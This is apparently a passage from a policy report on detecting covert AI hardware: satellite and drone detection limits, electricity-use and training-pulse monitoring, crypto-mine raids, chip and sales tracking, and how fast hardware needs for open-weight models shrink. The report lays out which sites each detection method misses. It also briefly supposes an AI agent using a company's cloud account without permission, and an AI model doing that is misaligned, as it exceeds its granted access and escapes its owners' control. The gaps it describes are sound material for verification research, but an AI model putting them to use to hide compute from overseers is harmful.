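| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | A thousand busy agents need somewhat more |
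| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses | 64-accelerator system (144) |
| 18 | 14.5 kW | Nothing distinctive | Any building with a server room | Eight-accelerator server |
| 0.3 | 0.8 kW | Nothing | Any home | Desktop build |

The data-centre counts include every site above the given power and come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Developers have built a lot since then, so the true numbers are surely higher.

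All three installations are at or near the bottom of the scale. Even the accelerators for a thousand busy agents would draw only 1.6 to 3.1 MW, closer to the demand of a hospital than to that of a frontier training site. A cluster that trains a frontier model draws 18 to 180 MW, well inside the range visible to satellites. Satellites are therefore fairly good at detecting secret training but poor at detecting secret use of an existing model.

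The evidence for the 10 MW threshold comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. With such a tiny sample, a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in 16.

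Koopmanschap and Barten write that the figure rests on a single study, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found with more effort. Intelligence agencies may already do better than published research. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undiscovered cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

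The threshold is safer to state in megawatts than in chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in late 2028, or 0.44 kW each, compared with 1.2 kW now. At that ratio, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw only 4.4 MW, and the classifier has not performed well on sites that small.

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. But they show only the outside of a building, and a government can bar them from its airspace. Sensors on the ground can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, or the electromagnetic emissions of the computers. These sensors have to be close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

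### What electricity records show

Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses. A busy data centre's load is high and nearly flat around the clock, while most businesses use much less at night.

Many other customers also have flat loads. The power company would certainly notice a 10 MW customer, but that customer could be a paper mill, a smelter, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 1 MW customer could be a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100 kW customer could be almost any business with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

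Training a fairly large model can stay within this ordinary range. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day. That averages 150 kW, close to what the 64-accelerator system and its cooling use. Running a model may not even draw constant power. An office server is busy when staff are at work and mostly idle at night, so its electricity use follows the same daily pattern as the lights.

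These records cover only power from the grid. This gap matters less at the largest sites, because power stations are visible too. TechSpot reports that xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start up its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, and that Epoch AI's researchers spotted them in public satellite images.

### The pulse of a training run

During a training run, a site's power draw rises and falls about once a second, a pattern that a fast enough meter can detect but monthly totals can't show. In each step of the run, the accelerators calculate, then exchange results. Their power use drops by about 30% during the exchange, and this affects the whole site's draw because they all do it at the same time.

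In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's supply cable could detect this pulse. Their method cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for one strong frequency that persists from piece to piece and shifts only gradually.

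Allowing for gradual shifts was essential. Every training step waits for the slowest accelerator, so an overheating chip or a busy network link can change the rhythm for minutes or hours. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady pulse but only 59% when the pulse drifted slightly. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the new method detected at least 96% of runs at every amount of drift, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

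With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day has 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. With this stricter test, they still caught at least 87% of the runs in which the operator was trying to conceal the training.

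All of these results come from simulated data. The simulated training runs follow published measurements of real data centres, but the researchers built their own model of ordinary AI use and haven't checked it against real recordings. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training gives false alarms. A false-alarm rate now exists for a simulated site, but a regulator would want one from a real site before acting on an alarm.

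The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A longer average blends the high and low parts of the cycle and hides the pulse. Ordinary smart meters typically record a reading every 15 minutes to an hour, so the overseer would have to install a special meter and protect it from tampering.

That requires knowing where the site is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, separates methods for finding covert projects from methods for checking how declared chips are used. The pulse meter belongs to the second group.

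An alarm is a reason to send an inspector, but it does not prove that training is taking place, because the method detects any regular cycle of about the right length. Other software that repeats the same calculation can trigger an alarm, and so can an AI system working through a large batch of similar requests. Kimpson and colleagues even found such a cycle in the power-management circuit of a real accelerator.

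### Why running a model has no pulse

Inference lacks this rhythm because the work keeps changing. The software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the power or time needed varies slightly from step to step. Long prompts arrive at random and cause brief peaks. A large site also runs many copies of the model independently, and their power fluctuations partly cancel out. The total power still fluctuates a lot, but at no particular frequency.

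The method therefore can't detect a model that someone is merely running. The study treats inference as the permitted activity and uses the meter to distinguish training from it.

Measurements inside the machine can reveal more about what it is running. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment that distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using a probe on an accelerator's own power cable that took millions of readings a second. An inspector could use this method to check whether a declared machine is running an AI model. It would not identify the model, and the inspector would have to find the machine first.

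### The search for illegal cryptocurrency mines

Police and electricity companies already search for small buildings full of hot computers that use a lot of power. Cryptocurrency miners run specialised machines in them day and night to earn digital coins, and some steal the electricity. Malaysia probably has the best-documented campaign against these miners.

The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how Malaysia searches for Bitcoin miners who steal electricity. Drones with thermal cameras fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses looking for unexpected heat, police on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use, and residents call to complain about strange noises. The national electricity company also monitors smart meters and keeps a database of suspects, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion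 in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025).

The company identified 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the totals that a deputy minister reported to parliament: 75,578 machines, 3,049 raids and 629 arrests from 2022 to May 2026. A typical mining machine draws a little over 3 kW, so at about 25 machines per raid, the average site was using around 80 kW, or two thirds as much as the 64-accelerator system. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes smaller sites, raided in July 2026, where 71 machines had been running for about a month in four rented premises, using about 60 kW per premises.

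Mexico has had some success with the same approach. In September 2026, after dismantling a crypto mine whose 300 computers took electricity from a dam in the state of Puebla, the authorities widened their search to neighbouring states (Lyon, *Mexico expands hunt for illegal crypto mines*, 2026). Two months later they shut down a second mine in Puebla, which they had found with thermal drones (Novedades de Tabasco, *Cae segunda criptogranja ilegal en Puebla gracias a drones térmicos*, 2026).

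Theft is probably the main reason the Malaysian authorities could find these mines, despite the finding that a 100 kW site has no distinctive signs. If a street uses much more electricity than its residents pay for, the electricity company knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look. An AI owner who pays the bill leaves no such gap. Mining is legal in Malaysia for operators who obtain their power properly and pay tax, so the campaign is evidence that the authorities can find stolen electricity, but much weaker evidence that they could find a paying customer.

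The search can also be slow. The company puts its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about 330,000 ringgit per site. At around half a ringgit per kWh, an 80 kW site would take eleven months to use that much electricity. This estimate is very rough, because the sites that police raided may not be typical of all those the company identified.

Sacramento, California, better shows what happens when customers do pay for their electricity. For about a decade, its electricity company searched customers' records for homes where people might be growing cannabis under electric lights, and gave police more than 33,000 tips about "high" usage, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the programme in court. In 2014, the company treated 7,000 kWh a month as suspicious, and it later lowered that threshold. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program*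 (2025) reports that the company's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such usage. Reason reports that searches like these often lead police to fish tanks, medical devices and people mining cryptocurrency.

The 2014 threshold is a useful test for the three installations. Each runs all month in this comparison, with its cooling:

| | Electricity per month | Over 7,000 kWh? |
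|---|---|---|
| Average American home | 875 kWh | No |
| The same home with the desktop build | About 1,700 kWh | No |
| The same home with the eight-accelerator server | About 15,000 kWh | Yes |
| 64-accelerator system, in business premises | About 102,000 kWh | Yes, but so are many ordinary businesses |

A server would stand out in somebody's garage but not in a medium-sized office building, and most servers are in business premises. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the desktop build would flag a very large number of innocent households.

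Such a search may also be illegal. EFF reports that a Sacramento court ordered the programme to end because it broke a state privacy law that, with narrow exceptions, bars companies from disclosing customers' electricity use. An overseer who already suspects a particular address has a much stronger case for requesting its records than one who wants to search everybody's.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

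If small buildings all look alike, an overseer can try to track the chips instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three reasons why a treaty should focus on chips.

A state could divide a prohibited training run among many sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each have 100,000 chips in total, as many as one giant site, and improvements in training methods are making it easier to combine them. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider this too little to be a useful sign, and the satellite classifier worked only on larger sites.

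They also point out that chips are closer than data centres to what the treaty is trying to control. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI in 2024. That share has surely fallen, but a search for data centres would still find many sites with no AI accelerators, including secret government sites that no state would want to open to foreign inspectors. The chip supply is also easy to monitor, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced processors.

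Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both data centres and chips. They think monitoring data centres alone may be enough for a government regulating its own companies, which are less likely to go to great lengths to hide. The case for monitoring chips is strongest for those not yet made, since chips already sold are harder to trace.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million accelerators in its data to an owner. Its survey of individual data centres, which looked only for large sites, covers 15% of the total. Epoch AI notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

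"Traced to an owner" here means assigned to one by statistical estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from company accounts, analysts and news reports, then divides them among buyers using whatever the companies disclose. The resulting figures have a margin of error and don't identify individual chips or show which country they are in. Chips that a cloud company rents out count as the cloud company's, the figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and many smaller buyers are grouped under "Other". These data are very useful for judging how many chips could be missing, but they don't help an inspector find out whether a particular firm has an eight-accelerator server.

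### Other records and people

The sale is probably the best record of a single server. The machine usually comes from a specialist manufacturer or reseller, which will have the buyer's name, a delivery address and often a support contract. An authority that can demand those records could list most of the servers sold new in its country. Most of the owners would be lawful, so the list is a starting point for questions. The desktop build uses consumer and second-hand parts, which leave no comparable trail.

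If someone rents the hardware instead, the cloud company already has detailed records. Ansari lists the type and number of accelerators, hours of use, power draw and network traffic, which providers collect for billing and fraud detection. He rates this kind of monitoring as possible today.

A customer can also discover unauthorized use from its cloud bill. Suppose an intruder, or an AI agent acting without permission, uses a company's cloud account to run a large model on eight accelerators. At $1.80 per accelerator per hour, this adds about $350 a day, or over $10,000 a month. A small firm would notice that on its next bill, but a company that spends millions a month on computing might not.

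Unexplained use of a company's own machines is a similar sign, and the company can check for it without outside authority. The software that assigns jobs to accelerators lists which ones are free, and a power meter shows which are idle. The machine with four H100s that Vercellino and colleagues measured drew 0.42 kW when idle and about 2.8 kW when busy. If such a machine is listed as free but the meter reads 2.8 kW, an unlisted job is running on it. The cause will usually be a forgotten experiment or an engineer who bypassed the queue, and finding out takes a few minutes.

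Automatic classifiers can help in larger data centres. Ansari cites one that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy each accelerator was. The operators of those data centres cooperated, and it is unknown how well the classifier would work if an operator tried to hide the training.

People are often the best source, because they can say which model is running and whether anyone authorised it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, and note that both have a long history in other fields. Even exposing a Bitcoin mine can depend on people. The Star describes a half-empty Malaysian shopping mall that took in miners in early 2022. They had left by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the operation went viral.

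Smaller sites have fewer potential informants. A training cluster needs hundreds of builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. An eight-accelerator server may involve only an electrician, a supplier and one or two administrators. The owner of the desktop build may be the only person who knows about it.

The sizes in this table are rough, and the ones for heat and household electricity come from searches for other things.

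| Sign | Smallest site it is likely to reveal | Cooperation needed | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant in satellite images | About 10 MW | None | Data centre without AI chips |
| Heat seen from a drone | Tens of kilowatts | Permission to fly | Bakery, laundry or cryptocurrency mine |
| High, flat electricity use | About 10 kW in a home, 10 MW among businesses | Electricity company, and often a court | Heat pump, large house, cold store or factory |
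| Stolen electricity | Tens of kilowatts | Electricity company | Faulty meter or ordinary theft |
| Training pulse | A cluster of many accelerators; never shows a model that is only running | Access to the site's supply cable | Other software with a regular cycle |
| Sales records | One server | Manufacturers and resellers | Lawful buyer |
| Cloud records | One accelerator | Cloud company | Customer with a large lawful job |
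| Unexplained use of a company's own machines | One accelerator | The company | Forgotten experiment |
| Whistleblower | Any site that more than one person knows about | Legal protection for informants | Mistaken or malicious report |

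## How quickly a hardware estimate goes out of date

An estimate for a specific model barely goes out of date, because the size of its published weights doesn't change. Kimi K3's, for example, take up 1,560 GB. Estimates that aren't tied to one model go out of date quickly. The hardware needed to run the best open-weight model keeps growing as developers release larger ones, so a two-year-old figure can be far too low. Reaching any fixed level of ability takes less hardware over time, so an estimate of that age can be far too high.

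### The largest models are getting bigger

The largest leading open-weight models roughly quadrupled in size in 19 months:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1.0 trillion | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

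The sizes of the first three come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Active parameters grew more slowly, from 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3 to 104 billion in K3.

This is a doubling about every nine months, though four models are weak evidence of a trend. Another doubling by spring 2027 would produce a model with about 3,100 GB of weights, more than today's eight-accelerator server can hold. But growth comes in jumps, and K3.1 Pro is no larger than K3. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka lists at 1.1 trillion parameters, scores only slightly lower on the same index (323 against 337).

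The files have grown less than the parameter counts because developers now use fewer bits per parameter. DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, so its weights take up about 671 GB, and K3's files are only 2.3 times as large. Developers will find it hard to shrink files this way again, because going from 4 bits to 2 reduces quality much more than going from 8 to 4.

### The same ability needs less hardware

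In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card could run models about as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It first worked out the largest model that would fit on each card, assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter, a cache for 8,000 tokens of text and 2 GiB for software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for a 24 GB card and 40 billion for a 32 GB one. Epoch AI then plotted the scores of the best models under that limit by release date, did the same for the best models of any size, and measured the average gap between the two trend lines.

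The gap was 6.3 to 7.4 months on two knowledge and reasoning tests and a combined index, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, although voters also respond to things like style.

The 8,000-token assumption is also optimistic. Epoch AI notes that some reasoning models already averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache from about 6.6 to 15 GiB. On a 32 GB card, that leaves room for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

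Those data end in August 2025, but a later Epoch AI table allows a rough update. It gives Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, a score of 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. If o3 was the first model to pass it, the lag is still within the original range.

The same table shows how fast the hardware needed for a fixed score can shrink. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters like V3, scored 142.2. Nine months later, the Qwen model did about as well with a nineteenth of the parameters. This is probably close to a best case, because the margins of error are wide and the comparison uses one favourable pair of models. DeepSeek reports a smaller improvement within its own range. Its V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, beats the 671-billion-parameter V3.2 on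 most tests when both are compared before their final training.

The model size needed for factual knowledge seems to be shrinking much less than the size needed for reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash comes close to the much larger V4-Pro on reasoning when it can think for longer, but trails it on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from how many facts it knows. It put Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, at 909 billion. Its estimates for other Kimi models of that size ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion, so factual knowledge does indicate size, but only roughly.

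*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with 375 billion parameters, which approaches the best proprietary models on agent tasks but is well behind them on expert science. The comparison appears to leave out Kimi K3, since it ranks GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models on a coding test where Moonshot reports a higher score for K3. An owner can partly make up for a model's missing knowledge by giving it reference documents to search on a drive, which is far cheaper than adding accelerator memory.

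### How far open-weight models trail

How soon a new ability can be run locally also depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better.

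The estimated lag for open-weight models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When it required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Raschka's December 2026 analysis uses exact scores and gives a shorter lag for the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. K3 was 95 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so there is no obvious trend.

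Other measures mostly give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private figure is probably the better guide to practical work. An overseer worried about a dangerous ability should plan around the shorter figures, because preparing too late is worse than preparing too early.

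These lags give a rough forecast for the example model. A proprietary model first reached K3.1 Pro's score around the start of September 2026. If the 6-to-12-month lag for gaming cards still holds, a model that matches K3.1 Pro on benchmarks will first run on one gaming card between March and September 2027. It will probably know less than K3.1 Pro and be less reliable on long tasks.

### Cheaper training and smaller models

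Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range far too wide to set a lasting rule. Training a model like K3 takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 19 times the limit of 10²⁴ in the proposed international agreement. A developer could train an equally good model within that limit after 2.7 years if the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, or after about nine months if it falls by a factor of 60.

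Barnett concludes that governments would have to lower such thresholds over time. They would probably also have to restrict some AI research to delay AI progress by more than a few months. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably stop working altogether if progress continued until one gaming card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

These factors do not apply to the hardware for running a model. A developer who gets the same result from a tenth of the training text cuts the computing for training by 90%, but the finished model takes up just as much memory. Using fewer active parameters also reduces the computing for training, but the model may then need more experts in total to perform as well, which increases the memory it takes up.

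The effect in practice depends on how developers use the savings. V4-Flash has 58% fewer parameters than V3.2, and its main training needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 40% less than the 4.2 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for V3.2. Moonshot AI reports that K3's design turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's, but it used the improvement to build a better model with 2.8 times as many parameters.

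A developer can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. V4-Flash was trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, which is probably part of why it performs so well for its size.

### A model a tenth of the size

Suppose a developer matched K3's ability with a tenth of the parameters, both total and active. The weights would then take:

280 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 140 GB

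With the same overheads as K3's published files, the total would be about 156 GB. V4-Flash is already this size, but DeepSeek compares its reasoning with the leading models of late 2025, not with K3.

| | Kimi K3 | The same ability with a tenth of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 1,560 GB | About 156 GB |
| Smallest machine that runs it fast | Eight 288 GB accelerators | One 288 GB accelerator |
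| Power for computing | 14.5 kW | About 1.8 kW |
| Monthly electricity for a home with this machine | 15,000 kWh | About 2,600 kWh |
| Over the proposed 1,280 GB memory limit? | Yes | No |

One accelerator would have about 100 GB left for the cache after the usual reserve. The eight-accelerator server could hold a copy of the model on each accelerator and serve many more people than it does now.

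The desktop build would be enough for one person. All the weights would fit in its RAM and graphics cards, so it wouldn't need Optane. Generating each token would require reading about a tenth as much data, so the speed might rise from 3 tokens per second to roughly 30. That is about the speed each of 64 users gets from today's server.

High household electricity use would disappear as a sign. A server in a garage uses about twice the 7,000 kWh a month that Sacramento's electricity company once treated as suspicious, but a machine with one accelerator would stay well below that threshold. If the owner chose the desktop build, there would be no specialist sales record either. To cover the same ability, the proposed memory limit would have to fall to about 150 GB, which is less than the 160 GB in just two H100s.

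### Is there a minimum?

Researchers disagree about how far this shrinking can go. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a different kind of AI, closer to how the human brain learns, could need very little hardware. The main reason to take this seriously is the brain itself, which runs on about 20 watts and learns from at most a few billion words in a lifetime, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. If a program could learn as efficiently, it would not need large training clusters or large servers, and most controls that depend on hardware would fail together.

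However, nobody has built such a system. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, while an accelerator spends much of its time and energy fetching weights from memory, so a program that copied the brain's methods might need far more than 20 watts on today's chips. Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient kind of AI a speculative possibility, but notes a spectrum between ordinary progress and an entirely new approach. Reasoning models, which get better results by running for longer, are somewhere on that spectrum.

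Others expect useful AI to stay expensive to run, because people will ask models to reason for longer and will run more of them together. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis cites earlier work that found the average length of reasoning models' output grew about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain in speed would make answers only twice as fast a year later. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a commentary by Emberson and Sevilla, who estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold. If so, anyone who needs a lot of computing, authorised or not, will face more competition for it.

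These figures don't establish a minimum. Some of the growth in demand comes from having more users, and the owner of a small machine doesn't have to use the longest possible reasoning. Smaller models also produce more tokens for the same amount of arithmetic. V4-Flash, which has about a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, can produce nearly four times as many.

Much of the disagreement is about what "useful" means. A criminal who wants help with one particular task needs a fixed level of ability, and the hardware for that will almost certainly keep getting cheaper. A group of AI agents trying to compete with a large company has to keep up with rivals that are also improving, so its hardware needs may well grow. For the next year or two, current trends are a better basis for planning than a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. But it would be reckless for a treaty meant to last for decades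 to assume that dangerous AI will always need a server. If Byrnes is right, a steady decline in hardware needs might not give much warning that this has changed.

### Dating an estimate

An estimate should include enough detail for someone else to check it later. For the eight-accelerator server, the record might read: "5 December 2026. Kimi K3, published 4-bit files, 1,560 GB. Up to 16 conversations of 131,072 tokens. Eight 288 GB accelerators, 10% of memory in reserve." Without the model's name and the number of bits, a reader can't tell whether a different figure comes from new technology or different assumptions.

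The parts of an estimate age at different speeds. The periods below are rules of thumb.

| Part of the estimate | Good for | When to redo it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for a named model's weights | Indefinitely | The owner changes the model or compresses it |
| Speed on a particular machine | A few months | A major update to the software that runs the model |
| Price | A few weeks | Before ordering, especially while memory prices are rising |
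| Hardware for the best open-weight model | Three to six months | A larger leading model comes out |
| Hardware for a given level of ability | Six months | A smaller model passes the same tests |
| Legal limit on computing or memory | A year at most | A model of concern fits under the limit |

A change in use, such as an office moving from occasional questions to agents, can outdate an estimate sooner than any new model.

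The most useful test for an owner is to run a fixed set of tasks from their own work on each promising smaller model. Public benchmarks can suggest which models to try, but developers may have tuned small models to score well on them. A regulator could test for the abilities it worries about in the same way, and record the smallest machine on which any open-weight model passes.

A new model release does not always require new hardware. Owners who bought a server for Kimi K3 in July could switch to K3.1 Pro in November by downloading new files.
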